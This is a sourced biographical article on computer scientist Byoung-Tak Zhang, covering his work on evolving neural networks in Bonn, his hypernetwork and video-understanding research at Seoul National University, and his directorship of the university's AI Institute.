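# Byoung-Tak Zhang: career from the University of Bonn to Seoul National University's AI Institute

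## Training in Seoul, Bonn and at the GMD, 1986 to 1995

Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁) is a South Korean computer scientist who works on machine learning. He took his doctorate at the University of Bonn in 1992 and has been a professor at Seoul National University (SNU) since 1997. People in Korean debates on AI turn to him partly because he started early and partly because of the posts he has held. He led SNU's AI Institute from 2019, chaired the AI society of the Korean Institute of Information Scientists and Engineers, and now runs a robotics company. In *한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야*, an interview for the news site ZDNet Korea, 진 (2026) described him as having watched AI develop for some thirty years and reported that he gave the government's AI policy an A minus.

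Since his student days, Zhang has worked on the idea that machines should learn instead of applying rules that people write. His work in Germany focused on this idea. He later added that human-level AI, his term for a machine that perceives, learns and acts in the real world as people do, needs a body.

### Rules, networks and evolution

Most of the AI that companies and hospitals tried out in the 1980s was rule-based, meaning that it applied explicit rules written by people. An engineer would interview a specialist and turn the answers into rules such as "if the patient has this finding and that one, suspect this infection". MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics, held several hundred such rules and chained them together to reach its advice.

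A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, counting some more heavily than others, and passes a signal on if the total is high enough. Training means showing the network an example, comparing its answer with the right one, and changing the connection strengths, called weights, to reduce the error. This lets a network learn to tell dogs from cats without anyone writing down how they differ.

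The idea dates from the 1940s and 1950s, but it fell out of favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that the simplest networks cannot compute some elementary functions. It revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates whether strengthening each connection would raise or lower the error.

Backpropagation leaves the designer to decide how many units a network should have and which of them to connect. These choices are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. An evolutionary algorithm can handle them because it needs only a score for each candidate solution. It keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, and varies them to make the next generation. Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, surveyed the many ways researchers had combined the two techniques, using evolution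 to find a network's weights, layout, input features and even its learning rule. He concluded that the combinations can do significantly better than either technique alone. However, they take a lot of computing time. Evolving a population of 100 networks over 50 generations means training and scoring 5,000 networks to get one.

### From Seoul to Bonn

Zhang received his bachelor's degree in computer science from Seoul National University (SNU) in 1986 and his master's there in 1988. His department's page and his page at the SNU Biointelligence Lab, which he heads, both list these years and give 1992 for his doctorate.

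According to 진, Zhang became interested in neural networks after he came across a paper on the subject by chance in his third year at university. If he took the usual four years over his degree, that was around 1984, before backpropagation had made the field fashionable again. 진 gives neither the paper's title nor its author, and the story rests on Zhang's own memory some forty years later. 진 also credits the paper with setting Zhang on the path to building robots that think and act like people. That may well be true, but the story also suits Zhang's position as head of a robotics company.

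Zhang's doctorate is better documented, because the German National Library holds the published thesis, *Lernen durch genetisch-neuronale Evolution: aktive Anpassung an unbekannte Umgebungen mit selbstentwickelnden parallelen Netzwerken* ("Learning through genetic-neural evolution: active adaptation to unknown environments with self-developing parallel networks"). The library catalogues it as a Bonn dissertation from 1992. Infix published the 268-page thesis as volume 16 of a series of AI dissertations.

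Zhang's doctoral supervisors are less certain. The library record lists none, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Byoung-Tak Zhang*, an entry in a database of who supervised whom, gives his adviser as "Unknown". Coursalytics' *Byoung-Tak Zhang*, a biography on a website that lists executive courses, names Gerd Veenker and Armin Cremers. Coursalytics seems to have taken at least his education from SNU, since its list of degrees reproduces a misspelling on the department's page ("Compter Science"). The Chessprogramming wiki separately lists a 1991 conference paper by Zhang and Veenker, *Neural networks that teach themselves through genetic discovery of novel examples*. A doctoral student's co-author is often his supervisor, so Veenker is likely. The Coursalytics biography is the only source for Cremers.

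According to 진, Zhang was a fellow student in Germany of Sebastian Thrun, who later led Google's self-driving car project and co-founded its research arm, Google X. Thrun received his doctorate from Bonn in 1995, so the two could easily have overlapped. But this interview is the only source for the claim that they studied together, and it mentions no shared course, research group or piece of work.

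### Small networks at the GMD

After his doctorate, Zhang moved a few kilometres to the German National Research Center for Information Technology (GMD), a publicly funded computing laboratory based at Schloss Birlinghoven in Sankt Augustin, outside Bonn. The Fraunhofer institutes, Germany's applied research network, absorbed the GMD in 2001. The SNU Biointelligence Lab's profile, *바이오지능연구실 (Biointelligence Lab)*, lists him as a research fellow at the GMD from 1992 to 1995, while Seoul National University's interview with him, *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, calls him a "senior researcher". His published papers place him in the GMD's AI research division in the middle of that period.

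Zhang wrote those papers with Heinz Mühlenbein, a GMD specialist in evolutionary algorithms. In *Evolving Optimal Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms with Occam's Razor*, they evolved a network's layout and weights at the same time, using a method they named breeder genetic programming. Most earlier work had evolved only the layout, or only the weights of a fixed layout.

They wrote each network as a tree, with the output at the root and the units that feed it on the branches. A tree can grow deeper or wider, or lose a branch, and still describe a working network, so the algorithm can move a branch from one parent to another. Between generations, they adjusted each network's weights by next-ascent hillclimbing, which changes a weight, keeps the change if the score improves, and continues from there. This is cruder than backpropagation, but backpropagation needs an error that changes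 smoothly. These networks were binary, with units that are either on or off, so their error changes in jumps.

That left the question of how to score a network. Scoring by error alone has a predictable result: the trees keep growing, because an extra branch can nearly always mop up one more training example. Zhang and Mühlenbein (1993), in *Genetic Programming of Minimal Neural Nets Using Occam's Razor*, therefore proposed a fitness function that also counts size against a network. Leaving out the scaling constants, a function of this kind has the form

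F = E + αC

and the search looks for the network with the lowest F. E is the network's error on the training examples. C is its complexity, which for simplicity can stand for the number of connections. The factor α is the price of a connection, in units of error.

A hypothetical example shows how the penalty for connections decides the outcome. Three networks compete on a yes-or-no task with 100 training examples. One has 20 connections and gets 2 examples wrong, another has 8 and gets 5 wrong, and the last has 1 and gets 40 wrong, which is hardly better than guessing.

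| Price per connection (α) | F with 20 connections, 2% error | F with 8 connections, 5% error | F with 1 connection, 40% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **0.040** | 0.058 | 0.401 |
| 0.005 | 0.120 | **0.090** | 0.405 |
| 0.06 | 1.220 | 0.530 | **0.460** |

At the middle penalty, the 8-connection network wins despite making more than twice as many mistakes. This is the right result if the training data contain errors. Suppose 5 of the 100 examples were mislabelled. The 8-connection network's five supposed mistakes may be exactly those examples, in which case the larger network has used its extra connections to memorise three wrong labels and will do worse on new cases.

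Bayes' rule gives a standard justification for adding the two terms. It says that the probability of a network given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the network, times the probability assigned to the network beforehand. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, −log P(data | network) − log P(network). The first term corresponds to the error, and the second is a complexity penalty if one assumed from the start that small networks are more likely. The trade-off that both papers' abstracts call "optimal" must therefore be optimal given a prior preference for small networks and a suitable α. The table's bottom row shows that a bad α makes the method prefer a useless network. Zhang and Mühlenbein evidently saw the problem, because their 1995 paper, *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming*, presents a version that adjusts the weight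 on complexity automatically during the search.

Zhang and Mühlenbein ran simulations on two benchmark problems, one harder than the other, with clean data and then with noisy data. On clean data, the results suggested that the algorithm finds minimal networks, with nothing the task does not need. On noisy data, the size penalty improved performance on cases outside the training set, which is consistent with the argument about mislabelled examples. It also made the search converge faster, probably because small networks have fewer weights to search over. This is decent evidence that the penalty works, but it doesn't show that the method would work on something like photographs or speech, where there are far more possible trees and each one takes much longer to score.

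### The case for learning and the case for rules

Zhang's clearest statements against rule-based AI are recent. He told 진 that people used to put what they knew into the machine as rules, whereas now they give it data with the right answers and the machine does the rest. He added that AI had in a way first taken the jobs of those AI researchers who stuck to the old methods. The evidence for his views around 1990 is mainly the titles and methods of his papers, which suggest a similar position. His thesis is about adapting to *unknown* environments, for which nobody can write rules. The paper with Veenker goes further, with networks that look for their own training examples.

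Researchers who built rule-based systems had serious arguments against neural networks. A doctor who doubted MYCIN's advice could ask the program to display the rules behind it, but could inspect only a long list of weights in a trained network. They could also point out that it was wasteful to make a machine rediscover from thousands of examples what an expert could put in a sentence, especially when few fields had that many examples in digital form. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a deeper objection in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because thoughts have parts that recombine. They argued that systems that manipulate symbols by rule have this ability automatically, while a network has it only if its designer happens to build or train it that way.

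The usual reply, and the one that best fits Zhang's work, was that experts cannot state most of what they know. A radiologist can spot a tumour without being able to say how, and no amount of interviewing will reveal the rule. Builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Zhang's German work also relied on human knowledge more than the slogan about learning suggests. He and Mühlenbein chose the tree format, the ways of varying it and the preference for small networks. This preference was an assumption about the world that they built in by hand, but unlike the knowledge in an expert system, it was general and applied to any task.

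It is a little unclear how unusual Zhang's work on neural networks was. 진 writes that they were outside the academic mainstream then and seemed a matter for the distant future. Yet in the summer of 1993 an expert-systems group at the University of Kaiserslautern, presumably not the most receptive audience, held a whole seminar on them. In the collected seminar papers, *Theorie und Praxis neuronaler Netze*, Wendel and von Wangenheim (1993) called the subject topical "again" and remarked that people often used the term as a catchword. Neural networks therefore seem to have been coming back into fashion, at least by the time Zhang was at the GMD.

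Events have supported Zhang's preference for learning over hand-written rules. He dates the change to around 2012 and attributes it to the data that came with the internet, more computing power, and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Neither the data nor the computing power existed in 1992, so his explanation partly supports the rule-builders, who were right that learning could not yet do most of what their customers wanted. His preference for small networks has held up less well. Penalties on large weights are still a routine part of training, but in the systems that finally beat rule-based AI, people mostly chose the layouts by hand, backpropagation set the weights, and the number of connections has grown from millions to many billions.

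## Professor at Seoul National University and head of the Biointelligence Lab

Zhang's fellowship at the GMD ended in 1995, and he became a professor at Seoul National University in 1997. He spent at least part of the time in between at Konkuk University, a private university in Seoul. His paper *GENIE* (October 1996) lists the address of Konkuk's computer engineering department. His lab's profiles omit the post, so it is unclear when he arrived and left.

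GENIE continued the work Zhang had begun in Bonn. A neural network held the system's knowledge and added units as needed, while an evolutionary algorithm searched for the examples to train it on next. Zhang tried the system on a robot learning problem. The idea that a learner should search for its own examples reappeared in his lab's work almost thirty years later.

### The lab and its name

Zhang probably started his research group soon after he arrived at SNU, but the evidence is indirect. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Team* lists its first graduate, a master's student, in 1999, and a master's degree usually takes two years. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Projects* goes back to a 1995 project on routing network traffic, but Zhang must have brought that one with him.

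The group seems to have been called SCAI at first. It entered a text-search evaluation under that name in 1998, and a former member's page at the SNU Biointelligence Lab mentions an "old BI/SCAI site". The group may have taken its present name around 2001, when Zhang became director of a Center for Biointelligence Technology, according to Coursalytics.

More than a dozen former members listed on the lab's team page later worked for Naver, the Korean search company. Jung-Woo Ha, who finished his doctorate in 2015, headed Naver's Future AI Center and then became senior secretary for AI planning in the office of South Korea's president. Honglak Lee, an undergraduate intern in 2002, became a professor at the University of Michigan and an executive at LG AI Research.

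### The brain as a model

"Biointelligence" is the lab's word for AI that takes its methods from living systems. The SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Research Overview* describes how the lab models information processing in molecules, neurons and whole brains, then uses the models to build learning machines. The lab's web profile lists the questions that motivate this work, including how the brain learns so quickly and continuously in a noisy, changing environment.

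A small child can learn what a cup is from a few cups, while a neural network of the 2000s needed hundreds or thousands of pictures. A network that learns a second task also tends to lose the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, on which Zhang's lab has published. The brain can learn from a few examples and keep what it learned before, so there must be some way to do both.

In his interview with Seoul National University, Zhang acknowledged the opposing view that, from a technological viewpoint, AI does not need to resemble a human. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in their standard AI textbook, noting that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. Engineers are also not limited, as evolution was, to slow neurons and about 20 watts of power. And because neuroscientists still disagree about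 how the brain learns, anyone who tries to copy it has to rely on a hypothesis.

In the interview, Zhang replies mainly by saying that he wants to build a human-like cognitive robot and claiming that real understanding requires a body. The history of the field offers some support to both sides, since biology has given researchers useful hints but few detailed designs to copy. The image-recognition networks that took over computer vision after 2012 descend from studies of the visual cortex in cats, but they learn by backpropagation, which has no agreed counterpart in the brain.

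### Hypernetworks

The lab's most distinctive attempt at a biological design is the hypernetwork. Zhang uses the term for a learning model made of many small, weighted combinations of features. Segovia-Juarez and Conrad had used it before him, in 1999, for a different model of molecular information processing. *The hypernetwork architecture as a model for molecular computing*, an abstract on the Foresight Institute's website, describes their model. Since 2016, deep-learning researchers have also used the word for something unrelated, a network that generates another network's weights.

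The hypernetwork came out of DNA computing. In 1994 Leonard Adleman solved a small route-finding problem in a test tube, using strands of DNA that joined into candidate routes. Zhang's lab wrote a simulator for this kind of computing in 1998 and began a long project on "molecular evolutionary computing" in 2000. The reading list for Zhang's 2008 Seoul National University course, *4541.676 Cognitive Machine Learning (Artificial Neural Networks)*, traces the hypernetwork back to papers at DNA-computing conferences in 2004 and 2006.

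To train a hypernetwork, the program takes an example, picks a few of its features at random, and stores their values together with the right label. It does this many times for every example and keeps duplicates, so a combination that occurs often has many copies. The number of copies is its weight. Given a new case, the program finds every stored combination whose values all match and lets each one vote for its label. It then adjusts the weights, copying combinations that voted correctly. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enzymatic Weight Update Algorithm for DNA-Based Molecular Learning*, write the vote as a probability:

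P(y | x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y))

Here x is the case, y is a possible label, and wᵢ is the weight of combination i. The term φᵢ equals 1 if combination i matches the case completely and carries the label y, and 0 otherwise. Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1.

Suppose a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each either up or down. The lamp is on when exactly one of A and B is up, and C does nothing. No single switch helps predict whether the lamp is on, because the lamp is on half the time for each position of each switch. The simplest neural networks could not handle this kind of function, but a hypernetwork that stores pairs can.

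The program sees all eight settings once and stores every pair. It then goes through them again. Each matching pair with the right label gains a copy and each matching pair with the wrong label loses one, with the changes taking effect at the end of the pass. For the setting A up, B down, C up, the votes are:

| Matching pair | First pass: on | First pass: off | Second pass: on | Second pass: off |
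|---|---|---|---|---|
| A up, B down | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A up, C up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B down, C up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **6** | **2** |

The right answer is "on", and its probability under the formula rises from 88% to 98% because the useful pair has grown while the pairs involving the dummy switch have not changed. However, if this setting is missing from the training examples, the vote goes 2 to 1 for "off". The remaining seven examples include "A up, C up" and "B down, C up" only once each, both times with the lamp off by coincidence, and repeating them does not help. Small combinations generalise well only if there are enough examples to outweigh such coincidences.

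The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features. A 100-pixel picture contains 161,700 groups of three pixels. DNA appealed to the lab as a way to handle so many combinations because billions of matching strands can bind to each other at once. In the test-tube version, each combination is a DNA strand, and the strand's concentration is the combination's weight.

Baek and colleagues used this method to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels, drew three sets of 33 pixels at random without repeats, and gave each pixel in a set its own DNA sequence. A pixel's darkness determined how much of its DNA went into the tube. An enzyme then removed the strands common to both digits, and the researchers copied what remained. In the lamp example, the same step would remove every pair involving switch C. Accuracy improved as they added training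 data. The researchers acknowledged that an earlier classifier from the group had only strengthened combinations, never weakened them, and that its test data were not separate from its training data. The digit task is still very small, and an ordinary computer does it instantly.

In *Hypernetworks* (2008), Zhang proposed the model as an architecture for human-level learning and memory. He based it on three principles he found in human learning: continuity, compositionality and "glocality", his word for memory that is both local and spread out. He contrasted it with the symbol systems of rule-based AI and with conventional neural networks.

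The same year, Zhang and Park (2008), in *Self-Assembling Hypernetworks for Cognitive Learning of Linguistic Memory*, trained a hypernetwork on about 290,000 sentences from television series such as *Friends* and *House*, then tested how well it filled in missing words. Using combinations of two words, it restored 699 of 700 sentences with one word missing and 178 with four missing. Using combinations of three words, it restored 637 with one word missing and 490 with four missing.

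All 700 sentences came from the training text, so the test measured memory. The figure of 699 also looks generous, because Zhang and Park give no rule for what counted as correct, and their examples at that setting include "he's coming into the way". Harder cases produced "I think but I am met him somewhere before". The model does recombine parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had said a thinking machine must, but Zhang and Park acknowledge that it has no grammar to determine which parts go together. Counting which words occur together was also an established technique by 2008, and Google had released counts from a trillion words of web text.

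The hypernetwork never became a mainstream method. The lab's later neural networks, such as the Hypergraph Attention Networks of 2020, use its central idea of linking more than two features at a time, but they learn those links by backpropagation.

### The Video Turing Test

Television drama remained the lab's preferred training material. In *DeepStory*, Kim and colleagues (2017) used 8,913 questions about the children's cartoon *Pororo*. The Video Turing Test project (2017–2021) moved on to drama for adults. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Video Turing Test (VTT)* describes the project's goal as a machine whose understanding of a video is indistinguishable from a person's to a blind jury.

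The project's main dataset was DramaQA, which Choi, On and colleagues (2020), in *DramaQA*, built from all 18 episodes of the Korean series *Another Miss Oh*. It has 17,983 multiple-choice questions on 23,928 clips, and each question has five possible answers. Choi and colleagues sorted the questions into four levels, loosely following Jean Piaget's stages of child development. They also built a model to answer them:

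| Level | Length of clip | What the question requires | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly under 10 seconds | One fact | 76.0% |
| 2 | Mostly under 10 seconds | Several facts together | 74.7% |
| 3 | About 1 to 10 minutes | Events in order | 57.4% |
| 4 | About 1 to 10 minutes | Causes, usually a "why" question | 56.6% |

The model scored 71% overall, compared with 20% for guessing. Choi and colleagues took the falling scores as a sign that they had designed the levels properly. But nearly all of the fall comes between levels 2 and 3, where the clips also become much longer. The model may have struggled more with length than with reasoning, since asking about causes instead of sequence lowered its score by less than one point.

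People had also made the task easier for the model by labeling the main characters in 217,308 images with their names, actions and emotions, and by replacing the pronouns in the script with names. A version of the model that used only the images scored 69% with these labels and 59% without them.

In the test, which Heo, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe in *Toward a Human-Level Video Understanding Intelligence*, five players answered 30 questions about the same series. Four were people, aged 4, 10, 14 and over 20, and the fifth was an AI made of two programs, one for multiple-choice questions and one for open-ended ones. After every six questions, 16 jurors, six of them AI experts, guessed which player was the AI.

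The jurors picked the AI 48.6% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from guessing blindly among five players. In the third round, 62.5% of the votes went to one human player, and in the fifth, 87.5% did. For the average to reach 48.6%, essentially all the other votes in those rounds must have gone to the AI. So the jurors seem to have narrowed it down to two suspects and then struggled to choose between them. Heo and colleagues do not say who the human suspect was, but the four-year-old is an obvious candidate, because they mention that the child was not used to writing full sentences or choosing among five answers.

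Russell and Norvig's pigeon comparison applies here. A jury can mistake a machine for a person because the machine understands the story or because it makes a small child's mistakes. A machine that understood the drama better than any viewer might well fail to pass as human. Heo and colleagues partly dealt with this by also scoring the answers for correctness. They found that the AI's abilities were much more uneven than even the youngest child's, but they set no pass mark.

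The DramaQA model was a specialised network that trained on one series and relied on hand-made labels. General-purpose models now take in pictures and sound directly and answer open questions about videos they have never seen. In early 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro finding a particular moment in a 44-minute silent film. After ChatGPT appeared, Zhang complained to Seoul National University that AI could not tell at a glance whether a conversation was an interview, a seminar or a discussion, but that complaint is now out of date.

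Researchers have responded with harder tests. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) introduced a benchmark also called the Video Turing Test, on the grounds that existing ones did not properly reflect the gap between models and people. It checks whether a model's answers are correct and whether they stay correct under difficult conditions. The paper predates the leading models of late 2026, so it cannot show how much of that gap remains.

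### The lab's agenda in 2025 and 2026

The Biointelligence Lab's home page now lists three research areas: embodied AI; multimodal models that combine vision, language and action; and what the lab calls fundamental AI research, meaning systems that find problems themselves and gather the information to solve them. The lab's current projects include humanoid robots and algorithms for tank crews and autonomous fighter jets.

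One of these projects, Learning By Asking, aims to build agents that detect when they are uncertain and ask questions. *INQUIRER*, which Woo Suk Choi, Youwon Jang, Minsu Lee and Zhang published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025, fits that aim. It appears in RnDCircle's *장병탁 연구실*, a third-party listing of the lab's work. DramaQA gave the machine questions to answer, whereas INQUIRER generates questions about a video, using a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. This is close to what Zhang wanted from GENIE in 1996, with questions in place of training examples.

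In 2026 a team from the lab under the doctoral student Yun Hye-jeong won an excellence prize in the science ministry's AI Co-Scientist Challenge.

### Posts and honours

Zhang was a visiting professor at MIT's AI laboratory in 2003–04 and at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute in 2013–14, according to the SNU Biointelligence Lab's department leaflet. Coursalytics dates the Princeton visit to 2014–15, but the leaflet is more likely to be right because it comes from his own lab. Coursalytics is also the only source for his visiting professorships at Samsung's research institute in 2007–08 and at CITEC, a German research cluster on interaction between people and machines, in 2011.

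Since 2016 Zhang has held an AI chair named after the steelmaker POSCO. In 2017 he became director of the university's Video Intelligence Center, home of the Video Turing Test project. According to the leaflet, this post ended in December 2021, but the lab's web profile still lists it as "2017–Present". The leaflet's date matches the end of the project, and the latest talk on the web profile is from November 2019, so the profile is probably out of date.

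Zhang has also chaired the AI society of the Korean Institute of Information Scientists and Engineers, according to his interview with Seoul National University, though the interview gives no years. Coursalytics lists him as president of a "Korean Society for Artificial Intelligence" from 2010 to 2013, which may be the same office with the society's name translated more loosely. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Byoung-Tak Zhang* lists him as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, a leading journal on evolutionary algorithms, from 1997 to 2010.

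SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Awards & Achievements* lists honours for both Zhang and the lab. Zhang received a research grant from Japan's Okawa Foundation in 2006 and, in 2017, the Red Stripes class of South Korea's Order of Service Merit for his contributions to information and communications. In 2018 the science ministry named his work on cognitive architecture one of the country's top 100 research achievements, and in 2023 the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society gave him its Distinguished Service Award. The lab's robotics team, Tidyboy, competed jointly with Pusan National University in Bordeaux in 2023 and won two leagues of RoboCup@Home, an international contest for household robots. It came second in one league in Eindhoven the following year.

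## Director of the university's AI Institute from 2019

In 2019 Seoul National University set up an Artificial Intelligence Institute (AIIS) to bring together AI research that had been spread across its departments, and Zhang became its director. In its interview with him, the university said the institute was also meant to support this research and widen its base. Professors keep their posts in their own departments and work with the institute as joint researchers.

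The institute combines core AI, such as machine learning, vision, language and robotics, with what it calls "X+AI", where X is any other discipline. In October 2020, the Korean technology newspaper ETNews described one way to combine the two. Cho Kyu-jin, a mechanical engineer at the university, had built a soft robotic glove for people who cannot grip. When the wearer looks at a cup through glasses fitted with a camera, the software recognises the cup and works out that the hand needs to hold it, and the glove closes.

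The director's message on the institute's website sets out three aims: human-level learning, a move from the virtual to the real, and work across disciplines. It also promises AI for all research, all industries and all people. The first two aims are essentially Zhang's own research programme. He told ETNews that the institute's goal was to teach AI by imitating a child's cognitive development, so that it could understand television dramas and react as people do. The main projects he named were the Video Turing Test and Baby Mind. He led Baby Mind, which was meant to let robots learn as infants do in their first two years.

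Zhang's profile dates his directorship from August 2019, but the AIIS *Timeline* dates the institute's establishment to 8 November and its opening symposium, "AI Beyond Virtual to Real", to 4 December. The most likely explanation is that the university chose him a few months early to set up the institute. A second symposium, on brain-like AI, followed on 30 December, and an interdisciplinary graduate programme in AI began in March 2020.

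The university's interview, which dates from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, calls AIIS the largest AI research institute in South Korea, with more than 300 full-time professors from 62 departments. Other descriptions give about the same number of professors but 72 departments. Both counts average four or five professors per department. AIIS's *Industry Collaboration* also lists 2,000 research fellows. The institute can call on all of these people, but nearly all of the professors would have been at the university without it.

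### The NAVER centre

The institute's largest known project was a joint research centre on "hyperscale AI" with the search company NAVER. They signed the agreement on 10 May 2021. "Hyperscale AI" was the Korean industry's name for very large models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. It had 175 billion parameters, mostly connection weights, and had learned mainly from English.

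According to the press release *NAVER and Seoul National University jointly establish Hyperscale AI research center* (Digital Journal, 2021), NAVER was to provide data and access to its supercomputer, while the university would mainly contribute people. NAVER researchers would teach at the university as adjunct professors, and students would get internships. The partners planned to spend tens of billions of won over three years (ten billion won was then about nine million dollars) and to build models that could handle language, images and sound together.

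The release counts about 100 researchers from both sides, whereas AIIS's *Projects* counts about 100 engineers from the institute alone. ActuIA's *NAVER and Seoul National University Collaborate to Create NLP Model* reported that the partners wanted a model that could surpass GPT-3, but on its project page the institute promises only a "GPT-3 level system" in Korean within three years.

NAVER had nearly reached the easier goal, and perhaps passed it, before the centre began work. On 25 May, fifteen days after the signing, NAVER (2021) unveiled HyperCLOVA, a language model that it said was trained on 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-3. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-3 was trained on very little Korean. Asia Economy's *Naver and Kakao Launch Full-Scale Competition in Mega AI Technology* reported that HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, though a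 larger model does not necessarily perform better. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), published that September, presented a model that had only 82 billion parameters but still did well on Korean tasks.

The centre itself mostly produced papers and trained people. When it opened its own space inside the institute in December 2021, ten of the university's labs were taking part, according to Asia Economy. Kang reported in *Naver and Seoul National University Launch Large-Scale AI Research* that some joint papers had appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. More than 50 students had worked on joint projects, ten of them had become NAVER interns, and two NAVER researchers were teaching at the university. These are good results for seven months, but neither report mentions a jointly built model.

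The harder goal became harder still when OpenAI released GPT-4 before the three years ended in May 2024. There is no sign that the centre produced anything better. The partnership continued in another form. Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Signs Agreement with Five Universities to Foster 'National AI' Talent* describes a 2025 agreement for 30 to 40 graduate students to do research with NAVER's cloud company, as part of a government project to build a Korean foundation model. Seoul National University was by then one of five partners.

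Zhang's role was institutional. He attended the signing as director and said that innovative AI research needs infrastructure and talent. The centre's co-directors were Byung-Gon Chun, a computer scientist who was also a deputy director of AIIS, and Jung-Woo Ha of NAVER, Zhang's former doctoral student. Chun (2021), in *Byung-Gon's co-leading the SNU-Naver Hyperscale AI center!*, described the centre's subject as "big AI models". Ha still listed himself as co-director in November 2022 slides for a talk, *초대규모AI가열어가는AI와공존하는미래*.

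The project also fit poorly with Zhang's views. He later told the university that ChatGPT was "on the level of playing with words" and that real understanding needs a body. Yet his institute's biggest project was a model that learned from text, though the plan also included images and sound. This suggests that he did not run AIIS simply as an extension of his lab, despite what he told ETNews.

### Member companies and the executive course

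Companies could also join the institute as members. HyperConnect, which makes a video-chat app, joined in January 2020, followed by LG Science Park that June and Kakao Enterprise in December 2021. According to the university's interview with Zhang, the institute had seven member companies in total. In January 2021 the institute opened a Center for Industry Collaboration to deal with members, under Ham Jongmin, a former executive at NAVER, Samsung and LG.

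A member brings a problem, and the centre finds professors to discuss it, sometimes for months, until they have defined it and have a plan for solving it. Members also attend two-day retreats, where they hear about recent research and meet students they might hire.

The institute's website quotes three members on how they benefited from this. NAVER spent a semester discussing a Korean language model with language specialists, which may have helped lead to the joint centre. LG's AI researchers had got as far as defining their problem. HyperConnect had trouble recruiting because few people in Korea knew its product, and says it hired dozens of engineers through the retreat. Although the institute chose these testimonials, the most concrete benefit they describe is recruitment.

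Zhang promoted the scheme in a statement that LG published when it joined. He said that the university's researchers expected to do meaningful studies while solving companies' immediate problems. Kyung-hoon Bae, who spoke for LG on that occasion, became South Korea's science minister in 2025.

The institute also teaches executives. 방 (2026), in *[포토] 서울대 AI연구원 '제 5회 회장배 골프대회' 개최*, describes a course, launched in March 2022, that teaches company heads, senior officials and professionals enough about AI to use it in their decisions. The university's professors and people from AI companies teach it. Graduates receive a certificate in the university president's name and can join its alumni association, which matters a good deal in Korean business. The fifth class finished in 2026, and about 70 people from all five classes played in their golf tournament that October. The institute has also run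 shorter programmes for the CJ group and for two banks, IBK and Woori.

### Ethics, law and trustworthy AI

The institute held a webinar on AI ethics with NAVER in February 2021 and a symposium on AI's ethical, legal and social implications in September 2023. The 19 professors on its people page include law professor Yong Lim, philosopher Hyundeuk Cheon, and specialists in textiles and German literature.

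The university's most substantial effort in this area is the Center for Trustworthy AI, which began work in 2022 with funding from the National Research Foundation of Korea. In *Director's Greeting*, Lee describes the centre's plan to define fairness, safety, explainability and robustness for AI systems, turn those definitions into criteria, test whether models meet them, and then develop ways to adapt the models that fail. Starting with definitions makes sense because a regulator cannot enforce "fairness" until someone has said how to measure it. This is difficult because measures of fairness can conflict, and someone has to choose between them. For example, a lender may want its model to approve equally creditworthy applicants at the same rate in two groups, and also to approve the same share of each group overall. If the groups have different proportions of creditworthy members, no model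 that is better than chance can do both.

The director, Eun-Ju Lee, is a professor of communication, and the first principal investigator was Haksoo Ko, a law professor. In *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*, Ko explains that he left to chair the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, soon after the research began, and returned in October 2025. Its founder's three years running the regulator may have given the centre useful knowledge of policy, but they also left it without its first leader.

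Neither Lee nor Ko mentions Zhang, and nothing shows that he contributed to this work beyond leading the institute while some of it took place. Zhang thought the humanities could help explain the human mind, which he wanted machines to match, while the trustworthy AI researchers are asking what happens to people once the machines are in use. He told the university that two hours with a philosophy professor had sometimes settled a question he had been asking for years, and he described philosophers and anthropologists working together on language.

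### One broad institute or several narrow ones

An institute with 62 or 72 departments can be criticized for spreading its effort too thinly, and AIIS's own timeline partly supports that criticism. In 2023 alone, AIIS signed six cooperation agreements, with partners including the state audit board, a finance institute and a transport institute. Such agreements are easy to sign, and few of them reappear in the timeline with a result.

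The university has chosen a narrower design for at least one subject. ETNews listed AI chips among the institute's fields in 2020, but in September 2026 the university opened a separate institute for AI semiconductors. 전 (2026), in *서울대, 'AI반도체혁신연구소' 개소…시스템 인재 110명 양성*, reported that the new institute would have 11 billion won over five years, with backing from the science ministry, to train 110 people. The decision may reflect how ministries hand out money more than it reflects on AIIS, since a grant with a fixed purpose is easier to win and to audit.

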